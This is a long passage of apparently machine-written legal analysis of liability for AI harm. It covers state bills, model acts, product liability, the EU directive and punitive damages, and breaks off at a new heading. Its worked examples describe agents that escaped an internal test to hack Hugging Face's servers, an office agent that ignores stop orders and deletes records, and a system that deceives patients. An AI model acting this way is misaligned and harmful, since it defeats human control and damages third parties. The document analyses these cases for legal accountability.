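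H 5224 treated an AI system rather like an employee, whose employer has to pay for the employee's wrongs, and did not declare AI abnormally dangerous. However careful a developer had been, it would be liable if its system did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it. This applied only if the injured person was not a user of the system, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could reasonably have anticipated what it did. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and some expensive modified versions.

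Crimes and intentional torts require a state of mind, so the bill required courts to presume that the system had the state of mind a person acting the same way would have had. A developer could not argue in its defense that AI systems have no mental states. But it could escape strict liability by proving that the system had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job.

In the hypothetical case of the accounting firm, the bill would have treated obstruction differently from malfunction. A clerk who heard "stop" and kept deleting a client's records would be committing a wrong, so if the agent did the same, its developer would have had to pay. If a software bug kept the order from reaching the agent, the developer could have argued that a clerk who had not heard it would have done nothing wrong by continuing.

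A Senate committee held the companion bill for further study in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Carson tried again in February 2026 with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026). This bill is broader because users could also sue and because it has no threshold for computing power or cost, so a small company that adjusts an existing model would count as a developer. It is weaker because a developer would have an "absolute defense" to every claim, including one for negligence, if the system had met the human standard of care. If a medical agent made a mistake that a competent doctor might have made, the bill might prevent the patient from suing the developer at all, even if the developer had carelessly failed to warn hospitals about that mistake. BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) records that a committee held this bill for further study too, on 26 March 2026.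 That often, but not always, ends a bill's progress for the year.

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) closely follows H 5224 but applies only to the company that first trained the model. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists the bill's most recent step as a referral to the science and technology committee on 7 January 2026.

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) would recognise that AI systems can be "inherently dangerous" but would still require proof of fault, making developers liable only if they had failed to take reasonable care.

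### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, which Rhode Island avoided doing. The Act is a model bill that any state could adopt, and the institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Alex Tsalidis (2026) published the bill with a short summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, on 24 July, three days after OpenAI told the public about the attack on Hugging Face.

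**Who is liable.** The Act applies to a developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that develops or controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. In the text of the Act, the threshold applies to the developer, although the institute's summary applies it to the model. A company that had once exceeded the threshold would therefore also be liable for its smaller models if they were capable of catastrophic harm. This partly answers the criticism that computing power is a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

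**Catastrophic harm.** The harm must take at least one of four forms:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries do not have to come from one event. If a developer's models caused 60 deaths in a hospital failure and 40 unrelated deaths in the same 12 months, the total would reach 100. The infrastructure threshold has no number, so a court would have to decide what counts as significant.

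Fixed thresholds create odd results. A developer whose model did $990 million in damage would owe nothing under the Act, while one whose model did $1.01 billion would owe all of it. The first victims to sue might also have to prove what happened to hundreds of other people. Victims of harm below the thresholds keep their existing rights, including the right to sue for negligence.

**Shared liability.** All the frontier developers that contributed to a model are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can recover the full amount from any of them. Suppose one company trained a model, another gave it dangerous new abilities, and the model did $2 billion in damage. If a court found the first company 25% responsible, victims could still collect the whole $2 billion from it. The first company could then claim $1.5 billion from the second, but would bear that loss itself if the second was bankrupt.

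**Open weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model, or models derived from it, for five years after release. The general rule has no such time limit and does not require foreseeability, but the Act does not make clear whether that rule would still apply after the five years.

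**Defences and exemptions.** A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Deployers, distributors, cloud providers, ordinary users and universities would be exempt, unless they belong to the developer's corporate group. The exemption would cover only claims under the Act, so the accounting firm that deployed the office agent could still face a negligence claim. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers or to force victims into arbitration.

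The Act also has no exception for misuse. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer could be liable for the deaths, although it would probably argue that the terrorist was the real cause. The Rhode Island bills would not make a developer strictly liable in that case, because the user intended the harm.

### Applying both approaches to the July 2026 attack

The attack appears to fall well below the ARCH Act's thresholds. It did not kill or injure anyone. Even the $100 million commitment that Hugging Face requested is a tenth of the Act's minimum for property damage. If the platform counted as critical infrastructure, significant disruption would still be hard to show, because Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

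Weil's general rule has no minimum level of harm, so it would cover the attack. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, which neither company disputes, and persuade the court that losses involving data qualify. It would not need to show that OpenAI should have stopped the test in June or monitored it better in July.

H 5224 would be more awkward to apply. Breaking into another company's servers would be a crime for a human, and a professional security tester who did it could not claim to have met the standards of the job. But the bill's strict liability excludes harm that the user could reasonably have anticipated, and OpenAI was using its own model. If its staff could have anticipated the attack, Hugging Face would have to sue for negligence instead. It could bring both claims, but it would have to argue that the attack was foreseeable for the negligence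 claim and unforeseeable for the strict liability claim. A legislature could solve this by specifying that the developer does not count as a user.

The ARCH Act has a similar problem with internal testing, which would matter if a future test did catastrophic harm. It declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model abnormally dangerous. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack, so its lawyers could argue that strict liability applies only when a developer has done all three. They could also point out that the Act lists "evaluation" separately in its definition of a developer but omits it from the activities it declares abnormally dangerous.

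The Act is better read as covering internal testing. The clause that imposes liability covers "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model" and does not mention release. Another clause lets a state's courts hear a case whenever the harm occurred in that state, even if nobody there could buy or use the model. Ramakrishnan opposes this kind of strict liability but thinks liability rules need to cover internal use because developers run their most powerful models internally. A state adopting the Act could remove the doubt by changing the wording to "development, training, evaluation, or release".

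### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers who pay for all the harm but earn only part of the benefit may withhold models that would do more good than harm. Weil replies that governments should reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than give developers a hidden subsidy by letting them impose risks on other people.

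Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a developer designs each feature. Suppose a reply about safe doses of a medicine is worth $1 to the average user, earns the developer one cent, and carries five cents of expected liability. The developer loses four cents each time the model answers. A large annual grant doesn't change that loss, so the developer would still train the model to refuse.

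This objection is stronger against the ARCH Act than against the Rhode Island bills, which protect a developer if the user intended the harm or the model met the standard of care expected of a human professional. It is also weaker for loss of control, because the public gains very little from agents that break into other people's computers. However, strict liability could discourage developers from running tests that reveal what agents can do, and those tests benefit the public.

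### Whether it would deter careful developers

A careful developer would pay less often than a careless one, because its systems would cause fewer accidents. But when an accident did happen, its care would not reduce the damages it owed. Ramakrishnan argues that this would leave a company's lawyers with less influence, because they could no longer tell its leaders that better testing might protect them in court.

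The problem is worse when the harm could exceed the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose between three levels of safety. The table shows what each would cost the developer under strict liability, assuming it loses all its assets if the catastrophe happens.

| Safety measures | Cost of the measures | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total expected cost | Society's total expected cost |
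|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but the developer saves money by choosing the basic ones. Under negligence law, if courts accepted the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million on them and owe nothing, while the basic measures would cost $60 million including expected liability. In this case negligence law works better, as Ramakrishnan claims.

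Weil also thinks negligence law would give the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive measures, but his numbers do not support this. If courts required those measures, complying would cost $200 million, while taking only the basic measures would still cost just $60 million. Neither negligence nor strict liability works well when the possible harm is 40 times what the developer can pay. Weil proposes punitive damages and compulsory insurance to address this.

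### The burden on open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor what people do with it, correct faults in every copy or withdraw it. Five years of liability for other people's versions could therefore persuade companies to keep their weights private. Ramakrishnan notes that this would have drawbacks, because independent researchers often need the weights to study how a model works, and open models stop a few companies from controlling the technology.

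Strict liability could also encourage developers to publish a model's weights to avoid lawsuits. When customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer's logs can show who did what, but victims of an attack by a copy of an open model may never find out which model it was. Negligence law creates the same incentive, but Ramakrishnan points out that a court could find the decision to publish careless. Under strict liability, that decision matters only if victims can trace the harm to the model.

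Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with every risk from open models. If publishing one helps rival companies catch up, and the leading developers then rush out a dangerous system, no court would hold the original publisher responsible. He suggests that governments may need to regulate open models directly.

### Which rule teaches the industry more

Negligence cases can show other developers what went wrong. To win, a claimant has to find out which warnings the company received, what it did about them and which precautions it rejected. Ramakrishnan notes that private lawsuits have helped bring about car recalls in this way. Under strict liability, a claimant could win without finding any of this out, and other developers might learn only that the accident was expensive.

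Weil sees it as an advantage that courts would not have to decide what careful AI engineering involves. Claimants would still have a reason to investigate, since evidence of recklessness can lead to much larger awards. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that the extra information would justify making victims of an obvious malfunction prove exactly what the developer did wrong.

He proposes a compromise within negligence law. If a model did something that would be a serious wrong for a human, or plainly failed to behave as safely as people were entitled to expect, a jury could find the developer negligent on that evidence alone. Courts could go further and make the developer prove it had been careful. In a case over the July attack, Hugging Face could offer the break-in itself as evidence of negligence, and OpenAI would have to explain why it let the test continue after the June alert.

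## Product liability: loss of control as a defect

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The modern American rule dates from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which California's Supreme Court held a toolmaker liable after a piece of wood flew out of its machine and struck the user's forehead. Courts later let injured bystanders use the rule, so a stranger harmed by an escaped AI system could in principle rely on it. The developer can argue in response that its model is not a product or was not defective.

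### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, like a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. A design defect affects every unit because the design itself is unsafe. A product can also be defective because its maker did not warn of a danger or explain how to avoid it.

Manufacturing defects should be rare in AI models because copies of a model are normally identical. If every copy of an office agent ignores an instruction to stop, a court is likely to treat the fault as a design defect. A claimant could still argue that the agent has a manufacturing defect because it departs from what its developer intended. This argument would be attractive because a claimant who proves a manufacturing defect does not have to propose a better design.

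A failure to warn is easier to imagine. If the developer's tests had shown agents continuing after a stop order and the developer had not told its customers, the accounting firm could argue that it would have kept the agent away from the backups had it known. But warnings do little for outsiders. Hugging Face had never bought the model, so a warning in the manual could not have protected it. In most product claims over a loss of control, the plaintiff would therefore have to show a defective design.

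### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. An office agent that keeps deleting files after an employee types "stop" would probably fail this test. The test works less well for technical questions. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited it to cases in which jurors can rely on everyday experience, and few jurors have any expectations about how a company should isolate a hacking test.

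The other test compares a design's risks with its usefulness. In many states, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. Suppose 10,000 firms use the office agent, and each year it ignores a stop order at ten of them, doing $50,000 of damage each time. A separate cut-off switch that works whatever the agent does would prevent 80% of that damage, or $400,000 a year. If the switch costs each firm $30 a year, or $300,000 in total, the design without it is defective. But if the switch also slows the agent down, and the delay costs each firm another $20 a year, the total rises to $500,000 and the developer can defend leaving the switch out.

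This test is close to the Hand formula in negligence law, and design-defect and negligence claims often depend on the same expert evidence. California's rule is more favorable to claimants. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant in that state has only had to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps claimants suing an AI developer, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about its design choices.

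The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that the search for an alternative design suits language models poorly. An engineer can suggest replacing a weak bolt in a car with a stronger one, but nobody can remove the part of a model that makes it ignore orders. The claimant might have to show that different training would have produced a safer model that was about as useful. It is much easier to propose changes to the software around the model, such as a separate cut-off, narrower permissions or a monitor that alerts staff.

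### Whether an AI model is a product

American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas. A reader harmed by bad advice in a book usually cannot claim that the book was a defective product. Software does not fit clearly into either category, and most people use frontier models as an online service without receiving a copy.

The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother in Florida sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service rather than a product. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product liability claims. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not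 where they concerned the ideas the characters expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the decision as part of a wider trend in which courts look at what software does and how a company designed it.

Judge Conway also let the mother proceed against Google as a component manufacturer. The complaint alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot and played a substantial part in integrating it. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model runs inside another company's office product could be liable if the model was defective, or if the developer had helped to build it into an unsafe product.

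*Garcia* has limited authority, because the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue and had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. *The Warning Label*, by the newsletter writer scenarica, reports that the parties settled before an appeals court could review the ruling. Other judges have disagreed about similar technology. In 2023, a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products, while a federal judge in the same state examined their features one by one and let some of the product claims continue. A case can still proceed on negligence claims if the product claims fail, as the state judge allowed. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features.

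Courts now have many chances to decide whether AI systems are products. The San Francisco Superior Court's order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) groups lawsuits over psychological harm to ChatGPT's users, twelve of them by the National Law Review's count. Despite its title, the order does not decide that ChatGPT is a product. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a related wrongful-death suit that includes a strict liability claim, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He also did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

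The developers' position has not changed. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one". MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports a related argument from Google, that complaints about the design of its Gemini chatbot are really complaints about the chatbot's words, which raise free speech questions.

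That argument is weaker when an AI system resists control. An agent that deletes records or breaks into a server causes harm by acting on a computer, whether or not anyone reads or believes what it writes. The distinction in *Garcia* between design and ideas should therefore favour claimants more in these cases than in the chatbot cases now before the courts.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question nationwide by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can already sue the manufacturer.

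PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, lists four grounds for suing a developer under the proposed federal bill: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Violating a safety law would count as a defect, and after some incidents a court could infer a defect from the circumstances, but the claimant would still have to prove causation. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, deployers could be liable for misusing a system or changing it without permission, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. Claimants would have four years to sue.

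The bill would set a minimum for the states. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that it would override state law only where the two conflict. Barnes & Thornburg note that the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. It could therefore cover the July 2026 attack, although OpenAI would probably argue that applying new liability to past conduct is unfair.

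Senators Peter Welch and Angus King also became cosponsors in March 2026, but Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) of 16 June did not list the bill among enacted laws. Interest has grown since the attack, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on 30 September senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability to discourage attacks by rogue agents. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

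### Control in the Frontier AI Product Liability Act

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, deals with loss of control much more directly. Alex Tsalidis (2026) published it on 24 July, the same day as the institute's ARCH Act. Under the Act, a frontier model is a product even if customers use it as an online service, and its developer is the manufacturer. Like the ARCH Act, it bars the defence that the model acted autonomously.

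The institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), says that the Act would apply to models trained with 10^26 operations and would spare startups and university researchers. Under the Act's text, however, a company counts as a frontier developer if it has exceeded that threshold or if it controls a frontier model, which the Act defines by what the model can do. A startup with a small but dangerous general-purpose model would therefore be covered. The Act sets no minimum level of harm, so a single firm whose records were ruined could use it.

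Courts would keep the three existing kinds of defect but would also have to consider other factors, including control, security and testing before deployment. On control, courts would ask whether the model gave a person a "genuine capacity" to "understand, direct, and countermand its operations", so that the person could have prevented the harm. The appropriate controls depend on how independently the model works.

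| How the model works | Controls a court would consider | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactively, under human direction | Approval of each action or output | The employee approves each deletion |
| Under human supervision | Monitoring in real time, with the ability to intervene | A supervisor watches the deletions and can halt them |
| Autonomously, within a bounded domain | Limits set during design, with continued monitoring, updates and the ability to halt the model | The agent tidies drives overnight but cannot open client files |

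A court would also ask whether the people in charge had enough information to spot a danger, enough authority to override the model and enough time to act. How much time they have depends on how fast the model works and whether anyone can reverse the damage. If the office agent deletes 50 files a second and the employee needs ten seconds to notice and react, even a perfect stop button would not save the first 500 files. A recycle bin that keeps deleted files for a month would be a better control.

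This is why the Act specifically addresses impractical off switches. A developer could not defeat a claim merely by showing that an off switch existed if nobody could realistically have used it. But an impractical switch would not automatically make a model defective, since control is only one of the factors a court must weigh.

The word "understand" is more plausibly read narrowly than literally. The Act refers to information about a model's behaviour that is sufficient to identify risks, and logs and alerts can provide such information without explaining the model's inner workings. Nobody fully understands how a frontier model works, so if courts took the word literally, every frontier model would fail the requirement, and the Act would come close to imposing strict liability for all the harm these models do.

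The table has no row for a model that works autonomously without a bounded domain, such as an agent that has escaped a test. A court would have to fall back on the general question of whether anyone could have prevented the harm. The Act also favours testing controls under realistic conditions, not only in a sandbox. This makes sense for a stop button, but realistic tests give an agent more opportunities to do real damage, so the developer would need a second layer of protection around the test.

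#### Altered models

Office software companies often adapt a developer's model before selling it. Under the Act, the developer would stop being the manufacturer only if someone else had substantially altered the model, the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the change, and the change caused the harm. The developer would have to prove all three conditions. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would a change the developer should have known its release would make possible. A developer that publishes a model's weights knows that people can remove the safeguards with further training, so this exception would seldom help it.

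The AI LEAD Act appears more favourable to developers on this point, because it limits strict liability when a deployer has made a major change without authorisation. A developer might gain protection through a contract that prohibits changes to the system. Under the institute's Act, a prohibition would not be enough if the developer could foresee that customers would ignore it.

Deployers and distributors could be jointly and severally liable with the developer if they helped cause the harm. The accounting firm might have to pay its client in full and then recover a share from the developer, but the developer could not shift its own share to the firm by contract.

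#### Missing records

For at least six years after deploying or releasing a model, developers would have to keep logs, test results, incident reports and records of who could shut it down. If a developer failed to produce these records, the court could draw an adverse inference, assuming that they would have hurt the developer's case. The inference would apply only to the factors the missing records concern, and the judge could decline to draw it. Even so, developers would gain much less from keeping poor records.

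#### What the control factors would show about the July attack

Approving every action would have been impractical with hundreds of agents at work, so a court would probably look for real-time monitoring. OpenAI could switch its agents off, but it did not detect the attack until it was over. The June decision to let the test continue would also raise doubts about whether staff were prepared to use their authority.

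If the Act applied, a court could easily find that nobody had a genuine capacity to prevent the harm. Hugging Face would not need to show which employee had been careless.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It settles a question that American courts are still debating. DataGuidance's *EU* explains that the directive treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

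Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test resembles the American consumer expectations test and does not require claimants to propose an alternative design. K&L Gates expects American claimants to borrow from the directive in their complaints (*AI Product Liability*, 2026).

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability if a defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This would have given the maker of an agent that learned to ignore stop orders months later a strong defence. The new directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after sale from software or updates under its control. The directive's preamble adds that a company that designs a product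 capable of developing unexpected behaviour should be liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Manufacturers keep a defence, which member states can restrict, if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. It would not help much when a system obstructs human control, because researchers have already seen models disobey instructions in tests. The defence does not cover a discoverable defect, even if nobody knew how to fix it.

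A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. Claimants in the United States can already demand documents after filing a suit, so this would change less for them than for claimants in many European countries.

**Presumptions of defect.** Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes three situations in which a court must presume that a product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise: the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred, or the damage results from an obvious malfunction during normal use. An office agent that deletes files after being ordered to stop is a good candidate for the third. The presumption for withheld evidence is stronger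 than the institute's adverse inference, because it covers the whole question of defect and the judge must apply it.

### A model that nobody sold

Almost every version of product liability would be hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of it. American product law generally applies to things that a business distributes commercially. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale, but OpenAI could argue that the version it sold had filters that would have blocked the hacking tasks. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability claim would face the same difficulty, since it covers products that were dangerous when sold.

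The institute's Act leaves unclear whether product liability covers a developer's internal use of a model. It treats a frontier model as a product for all product liability purposes, applies to harm within a state whether or not anyone there could buy the model, and counts a company that uses a model itself as a deployer. These provisions suggest that internal use is covered. But the Act relies on each state's existing rules on defects, which courts developed for goods on the market. A legislature could remove the doubt by stating that a model is a product as soon as its developer runs it with any possible route to outside computers.

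The EU directive exempts a manufacturer that has neither placed a product on the market nor put it into service. A product is put into service when it is first used in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if it was not already on the market. A developer that runs an unreleased model inside the EU might therefore fall under the directive, although it could argue that an experiment is not yet commercial use. If OpenAI ran its tests on computers in the United States, the exemption would protect it. The new rules also would not cover the attack, because it happened five months before they start to apply.

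There is a sensible reason to exclude experiments, because product liability developed to protect people from goods that companies put into circulation. However, an agent with an internet connection can enter circulation without the company releasing it.

### Claims by companies

In Europe, Hugging Face also could not sue under product liability law, because a company cannot claim for its own losses. The right to compensation belongs to "any natural person" who suffers damage, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. Insurers and others who take over an injured person's claim can also sue. For its own losses, Hugging Face would have to rely on national negligence law or a contract.

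Hugging Face's individual users would also have difficulty claiming. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, provided that the data are not used for professional purposes. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but copying a dataset does not destroy it, and many people use Hugging Face for work. The accounting firm's client might have a stronger claim if the client is a private person whose tax records are gone, although the developer could argue that the firm was using the records professionally. If the client is a company, it has no claim under the directive.

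The limit reflects the directive's purpose of protecting consumers, who find it harder than companies to buy insurance or negotiate contracts. This reasoning is especially weak for loss of control, because the victim of an escaped agent's attack has no contract with the developer, and businesses own most of the servers that an agent might break into.

American product law has no general rule against claims by companies, and the institute's Act would not introduce one. Hugging Face would still have to show damage to property, as in a negligence case. The AI LEAD Act may allow fewer parties to sue. According to Barnes & Thornburg, it gives that right to individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General, so a company might have to persuade an attorney general to act.

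### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have helped with both gaps, because it covered fault-based claims, which did not require a defective product on the market, and was open to companies as well as individuals. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and would have created a presumption of causation under certain conditions, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains.

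The presumption would have addressed a weakness in Hugging Face's case. Suppose Hugging Face proved that OpenAI was at fault for letting the test continue in June. OpenAI could reply that the agents later escaped by a different route, so stopping that run might have changed nothing. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed that the fault influenced what the agents did if that was reasonably likely. For systems outside the EU's high-risk category, the court would first have had to find that proving this influence was excessively difficult. OpenAI could then have tried to rebut the presumption.

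The proposal never had secure support. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation of AI. American pressure may have influenced the decision, but the article says the proposal's prospects were already poor. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

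Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The criticism is fair, because each country writes a directive into its own law. But withdrawing the directive did not make the rules uniform either. If an escaped agent attacks a European company's servers, the company must still rely on its own country's law of fault, and those laws already differ.

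## Harm too large to pay for: punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay at most 5% of the damages, and the victims bear the rest. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such defendants take too little care, engage too much in risky activities and have too little reason to buy insurance.

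Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse it could be. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, a company interested only in profit will choose the more dangerous release if that release earns slightly more, because either disaster would bankrupt it. After human extinction, there would be no courts or claimants.

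### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil argues for strict liability but accepts that it cannot by itself solve the problem of harm too large for a developer to pay for. He would add punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter. A developer would pay them when its system caused limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe with damages too large to collect.

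In Weil's example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a risky drug trial. It struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. Nobody wanted the system to deceive patients. A more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil calls the case a "near miss" and would make the defendant pay for that larger risk as well as the patients' injuries.

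The size of the award follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that would do harm *H*. The expected harm is *pH*, and no court could collect it afterwards. Suppose also that the system has a probability *q* of causing a near miss that reaches court. If the court then awards punitive damages *D*, the developer should expect to pay *qD*. This equals the expected harm when

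D = pH / q

For example, take a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, and value each life at $10 million. The catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 million. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, the award should be $1 billion.

Weil's full formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the charge among claimants. Each claimant's punitive award is

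S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

*N* is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages, $10 million in the example. *C_P* is the claimant's compensation, and *C_T* is all the compensable harm the system could have been expected to cause. If the near miss would injure one claimant, who would receive $50 million, *C_T* is 1% of that, or $500,000. The formula gives the same $1 billion if the last fraction is 1.

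Weil also suggests that courts could estimate *C_T* by adding up the harm the system actually did, but that would undermine the proposal. In the example, *C_T* would become $50 million and the award would fall to $10 million. The developer had a 1% chance of paying that award, so its expected payment would have been only $100,000 for a $10 million risk. Courts would instead have to use the harm expected before anyone knew whether an accident would happen.

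The last fraction measures how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. *E_P* is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of this injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. *E_A* is the average of these values for all compensable harms. Suppose a medical agent is equally likely to injure patients by deceiving them or by miscalculating a dose, and the injuries are equally costly. If *E_P* is 1 for deception and 0.2 for miscalculation, *E_A* is 0.6. A deceived patient would receive five times as much in punitive damages as a patient injured by a wrong dose.

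### How large a catastrophe the awards could cover

The judgment-proof problem also limits punitive damages, because the developer must be able to pay them. Weil estimates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable value if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, but only ten times that value if there are ten. For a developer that could pay $50 billion, the limits would be $50 trillion and $500 billion.

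Extinction would exceed both. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore an expected loss of $80 billion. If the chance of a near miss were 1%, the award after a near miss would have to be $8 trillion to cover that expected loss. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to obtain approval in advance, as drug companies do.

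### Limits in American law

In the first example, the punitive award is 20 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award against an insurer where compensation was $1 million. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. At nine to one, the award in the example could be no more than $450 million, less than half of what the calculation requires.

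The single-digit limit is not absolute. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the court had upheld an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done the other company far more harm than it did. A claimant could argue that a near miss is similar. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court said that the potential harm had to be to the plaintiff. Juries may consider the danger to other people when they decide how badly the defendant behaved, but they may not punish the defendant directly for injuring those people. Weil's award is almost entirely a charge for possible harm to other people, and a state legislature cannot override this constitutional limit.

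State law also usually requires conduct much worse than carelessness. Under the Restatement rule that Ramakrishnan cites, the defendant must have had an "evil motive" or shown "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would drop this requirement and send part of each award to an AI safety fund. Dropping it makes sense if the purpose is to make developers pay for the risks they create, since careful developers can create risks too. But the payment would then be closer to a tax than a punishment, and courts might doubt that a jury should set the amount.

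Some developers could still face punitive damages under existing law. Ramakrishnan thinks a company would invite them if it defended releasing a dangerous model by arguing that it had been unable to reduce the danger.

### Estimating the probability of a catastrophe

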